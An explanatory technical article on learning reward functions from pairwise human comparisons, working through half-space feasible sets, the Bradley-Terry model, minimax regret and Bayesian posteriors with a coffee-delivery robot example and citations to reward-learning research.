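# Representing uncertainty about rewards learned from pairwise human comparisons

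## Reward weights and what one comparison says about them

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from their choices between pairs of options. A person looks at two behaviours of a robot, or two answers from a chatbot, and says which is better. A program uses a number of these comparisons to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour or answer a number, with higher numbers meaning better. The program then searches for behaviour that scores well under the rule. Roboticists use these methods to fit robots to particular users' tastes. Developers of language models use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a model to score well on a reward function fitted to human comparisons.

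Many reward functions will usually fit every answer a person has given, and they can differ on cases the person was never asked about. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the established name for the set of reward functions that fit the answers, the feasible set, and call it partial identifiability when the set contains more than one. Researchers disagree about what a system should do with the feasible set. A few lines of algebra show why it contains more than one reward function and what shape it has.

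### Why people compare instead of scoring

People find it hard to say how many points an aggressive driving manoeuvre deserves, which is one reason why Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked which of two manoeuvres people preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks. They also used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically answered in three to five seconds. Part of the advantage did not depend on human judgement, because training on comparisons still worked much better than training on the true totals when a simulator supplied them in the simulated robot tasks, probably because the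 size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither format worked consistently better.

People can order two items more accurately by comparing them than by scoring each one. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each experiment had 100 subjects, some of whom gave numbers while the others said which of two items had the larger number. Subjects who compared the areas of circles were wrong 6% of the time, while those who estimated the areas put them in the wrong order 18% of the time. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. Comparing was also quicker in all seven tasks. If people compared two things by scoring each and subtracting, scores would carry at least as much information as comparisons, because the comparison could be worked out from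 the scores. Shah and colleagues explain their results by saying that people don't compare things this way.

Most of those tasks had a correct answer, however, and wanting something is different from estimating a distance. The two without one were rating advertising taglines and image-search results. For these, "error" meant the rate at which people disagreed with each other, and the gap was much smaller, at 29% against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for search results. Better evidence about taste comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which the same experts both rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more when they compared the paintings than when they rated them, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 (1 means the rankings agree perfectly). They made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but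 the gap remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the counts.

Comparison is not the better format for every purpose. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that a thumbs-up can be cheaper and easier to give than a comparison, and that a few of them will place an item roughly. (A thumbs-up is much cruder than a rating from 0 to 100, which may be why this seems to conflict with the timings on Mechanical Turk.) But one evaluator's thumbs-up may mean something different from another's. A comparison has a clear meaning, but only a relative one. It is ordinal feedback, which gives only the order of the items, while cardinal feedback would also give the size of the difference between them. Zhao and colleagues met this limit with their paintings, where the comparisons produced a ranking in arbitrary units and only the ratings could tie it to a scale.

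### From an answer to a half-space

To get from an answer to a conclusion about what the person values, one needs some assumption about what reward functions look like. The usual one in robotics is that the reward is a weighted sum. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, set it out in a typical way. A trajectory is the full course of one behaviour, a sequence of states and actions from first to last. A feature is a measured property of the behaviour, such as time saved or distance kept from obstacles, and φ(A) is the list of feature values for trajectory A, often added up step by step along the way. The reward weights w say how much each feature counts. Then

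R(A) = w·φ(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … + wₙφₙ(A).

The designer supplies the features, and only w is unknown. A feature can be any function of the trajectory, so a linear reward can still represent nonlinear preferences. For example, if the tenth minute of delay annoys people more than the first, the designer can use the square of the delay as a feature. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend linearity on these grounds, following Ng and Russell's 2000 work on inferring rewards from behaviour, and add that the weights stay easy to interpret. Rewards for language models can take the same form, but their features are harder to interpret. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe a reward that is a weighted sum of the components of a network's internal representation of a prompt and its answer.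 In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this representation has 4,096 components.

Now suppose a person prefers A to B, and answers without error. Then R(A) is at least R(B), so w·φ(A) ≥ w·φ(B), and moving everything to one side gives

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0.

That inequality is all we learn from the answer. In the space of possible weights, those that make the left side zero form a flat boundary through the origin, perpendicular to the difference φ(A) − φ(B). The weights that agree with the answer lie on one side of this boundary, so one comparison narrows the possible weights to a half-space.

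Only the difference between the two options matters, so if A and B took equal care, the answer gives no information about how much care counts. If A was better on every feature, a designer who already knew that more of each feature is good learns nothing from the answer, so the questions worth asking force a trade-off. The length of the difference drops out of the inequality, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one leave exactly the same half-space. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) mainly object to pairwise comparisons because an answer carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the winner was.

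With several answers, the feasible set is the set of weights that lie in all the half-spaces. It is convex, because if two sets of weights satisfy the inequalities, so does any weighted average of them. It is also a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Doubling both sides of an inequality doesn't change which is larger, so w and 2w rank every pair of trajectories identically and no error-free comparison can distinguish them. Only the direction of w matters, and researchers fix its length by convention. Shi and Knox set it to 1, as does *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026). With two features that both count in favour of a plan, it is easier to make the weights add up to 1.

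### The coffee robot

For example, suppose two features, speed and care, in that order, describe each plan of a robot that carries coffee through an office. The weight on speed is t and the weight on care is 1 − t, so the only thing to learn about the user is t, a number between 0 and 1.

The robot first shows the user plan A = (4, 1), which is brisk and a little reckless, and plan B = (1, 3), which is slow and fairly careful. The user prefers A. Under weight t the rewards are

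R(A) = 4t + 1(1 − t) = 3t + 1 and R(B) = 1t + 3(1 − t) = 3 − 2t,

and 3t + 1 ≥ 3 − 2t means that t is at least 0.4. So speed counts for something. Next come C = (2, 4) and D = (5, 1), and this time the user prefers the careful plan, C. Here R(C) = 4 − 2t and R(D) = 4t + 1, and 4 − 2t ≥ 4t + 1 means that t is at most 0.5.

The feasible set is the interval of t from 0.4 to 0.5. Before the weights were scaled to add up to 1, it was a wedge about 11 degrees wide out of the full circle of directions, because the first answer requires 3w₁ ≥ 2w₂ and the second requires w₂ ≥ w₁. Together these conditions also force both weights to be positive, so restricting t to values between 0 and 1 excluded no feasible weights. The two answers have removed nine tenths of the range of t, which looks like good progress.

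The robot then gets a different errand, and the four old plans are no longer available. It has to choose among three new ones: E = (6, 0), a dash with no care; F = (0, 5), a crawl; and G = (2.6, 2.6), which is moderate on both speed and care.

| Plan | Speed, care | Reward | Reward at t = 0.4 | Reward at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1 | 3t + 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| B | 1, 3 | 3 − 2t | 2.2 | 2.0 |
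| C | 2, 4 | 4 − 2t | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| D | 5, 1 | 4t + 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| E | 6, 0 | 6t | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| F | 0, 5 | 5 − 5t | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| G | 2.6, 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

E beats F only if 6t > 5 − 5t, which means t must exceed 5/11, or about 0.455, almost in the middle of the interval. A user with t = 0.42 wants F and a user with t = 0.48 wants E, but both would have given the same two answers about A, B, C and D, so no analysis of those answers can settle which plan is better. Plan G is worth 2.6 whatever t is. It is never the best of the three, because the better of E and F is always worth at least 30/11, about 2.73. But G is never much worse than the best, which will count in its favour under a cautious rule such as minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest.

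The robot could ask "E or F?", which would cut the interval at 0.455 and decide this errand. Shi and Knox build a procedure from such cuts, making up pairs of hypothetical trajectories whose boundary passes through the centre of the remaining region. With n features, the number of questions needed to reach a chosen precision grows roughly in proportion to n and to the logarithm of that precision, so the procedure takes relatively few questions. But an interval remains after each cut, and the boundary between some later pair of plans can fall inside it. The robot would then have to ask again, and it needs a reward function largely because it can't stop and ask about every decision.

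### People who answer inconsistently

All of this assumed that the user never answers by mistake. Suppose the true weight is 0.45, but the user misreads the second question and picks D. The interval becomes 0.5 to 1, which excludes the true weight, and nothing looks wrong until a later answer contradicts this one and leaves no possible weights. The procedure of Shi and Knox avoids contradictions by never asking a question that earlier answers already decide. That keeps the region from becoming empty, but it can't restore weights that a mistaken answer has removed.

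People are also most likely to make mistakes on the questions that would be most useful if answered correctly. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 would split that range in half, but no human can tell the difference between those speeds.

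Measurements of real annotators roughly support this. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when their first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". The sample is small. Switching to "about the same" also seems to have counted as a mismatch, so 58.6% isn't quite as close to chance as it appears. Still, more than a quarter of even the strong preferences changed on the second attempt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in widely used RLHF datasets the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent, so a few careless annotators don't explain the inconsistency. That finding concerns similar prompts, where some changes of verdict may be reasonable.

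The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the answer a matter of chance:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the reward difference. The probability is one half when the two rewards are equal and climbs towards 1 as the gap widens. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo first wrote the model down in the 1920s, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. One derivation in the paper assumes that odds multiply, so if people favour A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, they must favour A over C at 6 to 1. The log odds then add along every such chain, which is possible only if each option has its own score and the log odds between two options equal the difference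 between their scores. Thurstone's older model, which assumes bell-curve noise, usually gives very similar results.

For the coffee robot, an answer no longer rules out any value of t. The reward difference between A and B is 5t − 2, so a user with t = 0.9 would choose A about 92% of the time, and a user with t = 0.1 about 18% of the time. Seeing the user choose A therefore favours the first weight over the second by about five to one. The probability of choosing A now rises gradually with t instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at t = 0.4. The model can also fit a dataset with conflicting answers, and a wrong answer does limited damage if there are enough right ones. Liu and colleagues note that with a linear reward, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences.

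The model also gives the length of w a meaning that it didn't have before. At t = 0.45, the difference between A and B is 0.25, and the formula predicts that the user chooses A only 56% of the time. Multiplying both weights by ten keeps the plans in the same order but raises the figure to 92%, so a longer w represents a user who chooses more consistently. Shah and colleagues write the same formula with an explicit noise parameter dividing the reward difference. Doubling both the weights and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so the length of w has meaning only relative to the noise. Whether the rate at which people choose A reflects how strongly they prefer it, or just how careful they are, is a separate question. Under any interpretation, comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, because it doesn't change the differences. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) put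 it in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, the model fixes utilities only up to an additive constant.

The formula is a rough model of a person. It implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the options grows. Christiano and colleagues didn't believe that of their contractors, so they also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. The formula also implies that there is one underlying order. Fang and colleagues stress that no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The half-spaces can't represent these preferences either. The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the formula "a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well in RLHF".

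### What to do with the interval

Error-free answers narrowed the coffee robot's estimate of t to between 0.4 and 0.5, and noisy answers would leave that range less sharply defined. The robot still has to pick a plan, and there are four broad ways to do so.

It can keep the whole interval and choose a plan that does tolerably well whichever weight is true. Lazzati and Metelli argue for this when nothing is known about which candidates are more likely.

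The learner can assign probabilities to the weights in the interval, starting from an initial guess and updating it with each answer. It then chooses using the resulting distribution, called the posterior. Sadigh and colleagues, and later Bıyık and colleagues, learn weights this way.

The robot can pick one weight and act as though it were the true one. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods do this, including the most popular ones. The midpoint, 0.45, selects F by 2.75 to 2.70, while 0.46 would have selected E. The midpoint might be exactly right, but the robot couldn't know that. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* makes a related point about measuring progress. After a single well-placed comparison, the average of the remaining weights can align perfectly with the true weights while the learner is still highly uncertain.

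Another option is to ask the user a further question that allows a more detailed answer. Wilde and colleagues replaced the choice between two buttons with a slider, so that a user who prefers A to B can also show by how much.

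## Keeping every consistent reward and limiting the worst loss

The coffee robot's user gave two answers, which together place t between 0.4 and 0.5 but don't favour any part of that interval. A designer who wants probabilities over the interval has to get them from another source, and small differences in those probabilities can change what the robot does. Each plan's reward is a linear function of t, so its expected reward depends only on the average value of t, and moving that average from 0.45 to 0.46 switches the robot from F, the crawl, to E, the dash. The user has given no reason to prefer either average, which is why Lazzati and Metelli plan for the worst case.

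Planning for the worst case also gives a guarantee for every candidate reward in the set. Regan and Boutilier (2009) state in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that if the most a policy can lose is δ, then no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward in the set turns out to be true. Maximising an average gives no such bound, so a robot can do well on average and still fail the same minority of users on every errand.

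Economists who study how to choose policies from limited data often reason in the same way. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of that field, calls the minimax approach the most widely used in its theoretical literature since a 2004 paper by Charles Manski. The review also describes the worst-case figure as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. If the robot's maker promised to compensate a user for any loss caused by the robot's choice of plan, this figure would be the most the maker could owe for one errand.

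### Regret, largest regret and maximin

Write W for the feasible set. The regret of a plan p under weights w is the value it loses compared with the best plan q under the same weights:

regret(p, w) = max over q of w·φ(q) − w·φ(p).

The largest regret of p is the worst this can get anywhere in the feasible set:

MR(p) = max over w in W of regret(p, w).

Minimax regret means choosing the plan with the smallest MR(p). According to Regan and Boutilier, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested this rule without endorsing it.

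For the coffee robot, we can find a plan's largest regret by checking only the two ends of the interval. The reward of the best available plan is a convex, piecewise linear function of t. A plan's regret is this function minus the plan's own reward, which is linear in t, so the regret is also convex and is largest at one of the ends.

| Plan | Regret at t = 0.4 | Regret at t = 0.5 | Largest regret | Smallest reward |
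|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| F | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| G | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The robot therefore picks G, although G is not the best plan for any value of t. A method that first chose one value of t and then picked the best plan for that value could never pick G.

An older cautious rule, maximin, ignores regret and chooses the plan whose smallest reward is largest:

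max over p of min over w in W of w·φ(p).

Here maximin also selects G, at 2.6, but this agreement depends on the particular numbers. Suppose a lift added 2 units of speed to every plan. The smallest rewards would become 3.2 for E, 3.5 for F and 3.4 for G, so a maximin robot would switch to F. The differences between the plans would stay the same, as would the regrets, so a minimax-regret robot would still choose G. Maximin gives the most weight to users for whom every plan is poor, even when the robot can do little for them. Regret counts a loss against a plan only if another plan would have done better for the same user, which is Regan and Boutilier's main reason for preferring it.

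The robot can do better than G by choosing at random between E, with probability 5/11, and F, with probability 6/11. Its expected regret is 5/11 × 0.6 at one end of the interval and 6/11 × 0.5 at the other, which are both 3/11, or about 0.27. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same behaviour for choosing between two treatments. If one treatment is better throughout the set, the minimax-regret policy uses it. Otherwise, the policy randomises to balance the two possible mistakes. The lottery between E and F averages 2.73 units of speed and 2.73 of care, which beats G on both. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, make the general point that a randomised minimax policy never needs an option that is best under no feasible reward. So G is worth choosing only if the robot has to commit to one plan. But 0.27 is an average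 over draws, and on any single errand the user may lose 0.6 if the robot draws E or 0.5 if it draws F.

These figures depend on the convention that the two weights add up to 1. Comparisons don't determine the length of w, and doubling w doubles every regret. If the designer instead set the length of w to 1, the largest regrets would be 0.83 for E, 0.71 for F and 0.57 for G. The robot would still choose G, but with a wider feasible set the choice can depend on the convention. This is because minimax regret compares the size of one possible user's loss with another's, and ordinal feedback provides no information about how those sizes compare.

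### Finding the policy without listing every reward

A table is enough for three plans and one unknown number, but a robot that acts over many steps needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might be in. Even a small problem with 10 states and 5 actions has nearly 10 million policies. Regan and Boutilier modeled such problems as Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. They treated the reward r for each combination of state and action as a separate unknown. They described a policy f by how often it visits each combination, with later visits counting for less, so its value is r·f. This has the same form as w·φ, with unknown rewards in place of weights and visit frequencies in place of features.

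Their feasible set is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Each face comes from one linear inequality, which might express an expert's initial bounds, an answer to a question or something inferred from observed behaviour. Minimax regret then becomes a single optimisation: find the policy f and the smallest number δ such that

r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every policy g and every reward r in the polytope.

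That is an infinite list of conditions. Only the corners of the polytope matter, just as only the ends of the interval mattered for the coffee robot, but a box of 50 unknown rewards has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion. Regan and Boutilier therefore start with a short list of conditions and add to it as they go, a technique known as constraint generation. It alternates between two problems:

- The master problem finds the policy with the smallest regret against the rewards on the list.
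- The adversary problem takes that policy and searches the whole polytope for the reward under which it loses most.

If the adversary finds a reward that gives a larger loss than the one from the master problem, the search adds that reward and its best policy to the list and solves the master problem again. The search stops when the two losses match, because no reward off the list can then give a larger loss.

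Suppose the coffee robot starts with an empty list and picks E arbitrarily. The adversary answers with t = 0.4, where F is better by 0.6. Against that one candidate the robot's best plan is F, with no regret. The adversary then answers with t = 0.5, where E is better than F by 0.5. With both values on the list, the best single plan is G, at 0.4, and the adversary can't find any t at which G loses more. (Regan and Boutilier's policies can randomise, so their version would finish with the lottery and a figure of 0.27.)

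The master problem is an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. The adversary problem is much slower, because solving it means finding a reward and the best policy for that reward at the same time, with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting those variables take fractional values, which was far faster. The average error in minimax regret stayed well under 10%, but the search was no longer certain to converge.

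### Asking only about what affects the choice

Regan and Boutilier also used the solution to decide what to ask. Their questions took the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b was the midpoint of the values still possible, so either answer halved the range. They note that a questioner can turn this numerical question into a comparison between two outcomes, one of which is a gamble.

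They compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. The first, which they call halving the largest gap, asks about the reward with the widest remaining range. The second, the current-solution rule, multiplies each range by how often the minimax policy or the adversary's policy visits the reward's state and action, and asks about the reward with the largest product. If neither policy ever goes there, the reward has no effect on the current regret, so there is no point in asking about it.

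They tested both rules on 20 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, the largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, so the policy was provably optimal. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions went into proving it. By the end of questioning, 67.8% of the initial uncertainty remained, measured as the total width of all the ranges. Halving the largest gap cut that figure to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. With the current-solution rule, the system asked no questions about most of the 1,000 state-action combinations across the 20 problems, and as many as eight about a few.

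Except in the earliest stages, policies chosen by minimax regret with current-solution questions also had better worst-case values than policies chosen by maximin, even though maximin maximises the worst-case value directly. This happened because the regret-based questions had removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

The same pattern appeared in a more realistic task, allocating computing resources between two servers with changing demand. The task had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations, while the corresponding maximin method asked about 68% of them.

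The coffee robot can get the same benefit by asking one question, "E or F?" Either answer cuts the interval at 5/11, which leaves about half of it and removes all the regret. A question that cut the interval exactly in half, at 0.45, would do slightly worse, because for a user above the cut the robot would choose E and might still lose 0.05.

In Regan and Boutilier's tests, a program answered every question correctly from the true reward, so the question counts assume a respondent who makes no mistakes. A later section covers how mistakes affect a feasible set. Zero regret also applies only to the current task, and regret can rise above zero on a new one.

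### How quickly comparisons shrink the set

A designer who doesn't know the future errands may prefer to shrink the feasible set itself. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give an encouraging result about how fast this happens. Suppose each comparison is a random half-space that contains the true weights. They show, with some simplifying assumptions, that each one removes on average half of the wrong candidates still standing. After k comparisons a share of 1/2ᵏ remains, and removing x% of the candidates takes

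k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons. Removing 90% takes between three and four, and removing 99% takes about seven.

The result depends heavily on an assumption that the wrong candidates are spread evenly over the half-spaces that eliminate them. Candidates close to the true weights are much harder to eliminate, because very few comparisons distinguish them from the true weights. With two features and boundaries in random directions, a candidate at angle θ from the truth survives one comparison with probability 1 − θ/π. Averaging the chance of surviving k comparisons over all directions gives 1/(k + 1). Ten random comparisons therefore leave about 9% of the directions, whereas the theorem predicts 0.1%. The theorem is a better guide when there are many features, because most directions are then nearly at right angles to the true one, and the first few comparisons each remove about half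 of the remaining candidates. Later comparisons remove a smaller share. Brown and colleagues say that sampling such random half-spaces is infeasible in practice, and use the result to motivate a way of ranking demonstrations automatically.

A learner that chooses its questions can avoid most of this slowdown by cutting through the middle of the remaining region, as Shi and Knox's procedure does. Finding the middle of a many-sided region is itself difficult. A common choice is the analytic centre, which *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes as the point with the largest product of distances to all the boundaries. A cut through it leaves two parts of roughly equal volume. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) adds that the cut should run across the region's longest axis, because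 otherwise repeated cuts can leave the region long and thin.

Shi and Knox give a bound on the number of questions, but Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) say in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that the analytic-centre method has no bound on the number needed to reach a chosen accuracy in the weights. The disagreement may arise because Shi and Knox's guarantee concerns volume, and a long, thin region can have almost no volume while its two ends are still far apart. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore start with central cuts, then switch to a procedure that keeps a finite list of candidate outcomes and discards those it can show to be worse. This procedure does have a bound on the expected number of questions. To allow for imprecise answers, they also relax each half-space by a margin δ, so that preferring x to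 y means only that w·(x − y) ≥ −δ.

They tested the method with human participants on a high-stakes problem, how to allocate donor hearts. Participants compared outcomes for the whole system rather than choosing between two patients. The outcomes were described by measures such as deaths on the waiting list, results after transplant and equity. They were hypothetical, so the weights would still apply if the available policies changed. Each participant answered about 40 questions on average. An allocation policy optimised for the combined weights achieved 95% of the value achievable with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. Both percentages are calculated with the weights learned from the participants, so they show that the optimisation worked but not whether the weights captured what the participants cared about. The best evidence on that question is that language models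 given the participants' answers and written explanations predicted their choices no more accurately than the weighted sum did.

### Questions chosen by regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) apply an idea similar to Regan and Boutilier's to robotics in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. Very different weights often lead a robot to the same behaviour, so learning the weights precisely can take unnecessary questions. They therefore consider pairs of paths, each of which is best for some weights in the feasible set. For each pair, they add the regret of following the first path when the second is best to the regret of following the second when the first is best. They then show the user the pair with the largest total. For the coffee robot, the only such pair is E and F, since G is never best, so this rule immediately selects the question that removes all the regret.

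Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio, the cost of the chosen path divided by the cost of the best one. Doubling w doesn't change the ratio, so this version of regret doesn't depend on the length of w, but it does depend on where zero cost is, which comparisons don't reveal either.

In simulations, they compared their regret-based questions with questions chosen to give the most information about the weights. For a simulated car with four features, both led to equally good driving, although the information-seeking questions produced more accurate weights. The regret-based questions did better on larger problems. One involved a mobile robot with 19 weights, most of them for areas that a user had marked as good or bad for robot traffic. After five regret-based questions, the robot had the user's best path in nearly every trial. With the information-seeking questions, the average path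 was still about 15% worse than the best after eight. Both kinds of question were equally poor at recovering the weights in this problem.

The regret-based questions were also easier to answer. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated user answered 94% of them correctly, compared with 84% of the information-seeking questions. The regret-based method pairs paths that would each be a bad mistake for someone who wanted the other, and such paths are unlikely to look alike. This partly solves the problem of the car that asks its owner about 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour.

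In the four-feature task, the quality of the learned path in training had a correlation of 0.92 with its quality in new traffic situations, compared with 0.28 for the accuracy of the weights. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted quality in new situations, because its weights belonged to particular areas and it learned little about the others by travelling through some of them. Designers who ask only about the current task are therefore assuming that later tasks will involve the same trade-offs.

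Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, use the feasible set in a way similar to pairwise regret. They generate many imaginary trajectories by choosing feature values at random. For each pair, they solve two linear programs to find the smallest and largest reward differences in the set. If both differences have the same sign, every remaining reward function ranks the pair the same way, so the pair isn't worth asking about. If the signs differ, the reward functions disagree, and the pair's score is the largest difference minus the smallest. For the coffee robot, E minus F ranges from −0.6 to 0.5, so that pair scores 1.1. E against G scores 0.6 and F against G scores 0.5, so the robot would again ask "E or F?".

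They tested the system on simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. Another part of the system had already used language models to propose the features. In one setting a language model also answered the questions, using a written brief like one a careful person might produce. On one version of the insulin task, the learned reward ranked trajectories much as the true reward did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same brief. On one traffic task the correlation was close to zero, and writing the reward function directly worked better. These comparisons measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the choice of questions contributed. The version that assumes answers are error-free used 1,000 of them, while each participant in the transplant study gave about 40.

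All three of these methods use the feasible set to decide what to ask, but not to limit the worst loss after the last question. Instead, Wilde and colleagues return the best path for the average weights, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take one solution that fits the answers, and Zilberstein and colleagues optimise a single combined set of weights.

### What the caution costs

One reason for this is that minimax regret is hard to compute in sequential problems. With a short list of plans it is easy, because one linear program for each pair gives the most that the first plan can lose to the second. Sequential problems have too many policies for that. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) cite a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They tried to reduce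 the work by listing only the policies that are best for some feasible reward. In problems with 64 states, the list averaged 2 policies when the reward had two dimensions and 6,116 when it had eight, and the time needed to compile it rose from about a second to more than 22 hours. Adding states had a much smaller effect.

Approximation helps a good deal. In the same paper, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2% for problems with 256 states and six reward dimensions. Compiling them took under two hours and could be done before meeting the user, and each calculation then took less than half a second. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier dropped policies from the list as the user's answers ruled them out, which made room for more useful ones. Oh and Kim found a way to compile the list in time proportional to its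 length. But the list can still be enormous, and a reward with thousands of weights, like the one built on a language model's internal representation, is far larger than any in these tests.

Under minimax regret, a plan the robot would never choose can also change its choice, and faster computers won't fix this. Suppose the new errand also allowed H = (9, −2.5), a sprint that spills coffee on people. H is worth 2.1 at t = 0.4 and 3.25 at t = 0.5. Adding H raises the largest regret of F to 0.75 and of G to 0.65, because both are now compared with H at t = 0.5. E's largest regret stays at 0.6, and H's is 0.9. The robot therefore rejects H but switches from G to E. Whoever writes the list of options has some influence over the result, even through options that nobody wants.

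The worst case may also be very unlikely. The robot chose G to protect users at either end of the interval. For any t between about 0.433 and 0.48, nearly half the interval, G is the worst of the three plans. At 0.45 it gives up 0.15, while F gives up nothing and E only 0.05. Someone with good reason to think that most users are near the middle would not choose G, but a rule that uses only the boundaries of the set can't take into account where users are likely to be.

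## Putting probabilities on the consistent rewards

A company that has delivered coffee to a thousand other offices may know which values of t are common and which are rare. The designer can use this knowledge by putting a probability distribution over the weights and having the robot choose the plan with the highest expected reward. If t is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.5, the expected rewards are 2.7 for E, 2.75 for F and 2.6 for G. The robot therefore picks F, whereas it would pick G under minimax regret.

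Averaging weights an extreme candidate by its probability. H, the sprint that spills coffee, made the minimax-regret robot change its plan. But H has an expected reward of only 2.675, so a robot that maximises expected reward still picks F.

Human error strengthens the case for probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every t from 0 to 1 remains possible however many questions the user answers. A worst-case rule applied to that whole range would still pick G after a hundred answers, just as it did before the first question. To learn anything from fallible answers, the robot needs some way to treat t = 0.9 as less likely than t = 0.45.

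### From answers to a posterior

The designer starts with a prior, a distribution p(w) over the weights before any answers. Each answer then multiplies the density at w by the probability that a user with those weights would have given it:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × … × P(answer k | w).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so the total probability is 1. Multiplying the factors assumes that, for a given w, a mistake on one question doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. In the Bradley-Terry model, each factor is the logistic function of w·(φ(winner) − φ(loser)).

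Suppose the coffee robot starts with t spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward differences for its two answers are 5t − 2 for A over B and 3 − 6t for C over D. At t = 0.45, the two factors are 0.56 and 0.57, and their product is 0.32. The product is 0.17 at t = 0.1 and 0.08 at t = 0.9. After rescaling, the probability that t lies between 0.4 and 0.5 rises from 10% to only 16%, because a user with such short weights often chooses the worse plan. If the weights were ten times as long, representing a much more consistent user, the same two answers would raise this probability to 75%.

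As errors become rarer, each factor approaches 1 on one side of its boundary and 0 on the other. If the user makes no errors, the product is 1 inside the feasible set and 0 outside it. With a uniform prior, the posterior is then uniform over the feasible set. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* models a learner this way. So a robot that averages evenly over the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 is following Bayes' rule for a user who makes no errors.

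With one unknown, a program can do the rescaling on a grid. With dozens of weights, it would need an integral over a space with dozens of dimensions, so researchers usually draw samples instead. The Metropolis algorithm starts at some w, proposes a nearby w′, and computes prior times likelihood at both points. If the value at w′ is higher, it moves there. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the value at w′ divided by the value at w. The unknown rescaling factor cancels out of this ratio. In the long run, the algorithm visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the list of visited points approximates the distribution. The probability that E beats F is the share of samples in which it does, and a plan's expected reward is its average reward over the samples.

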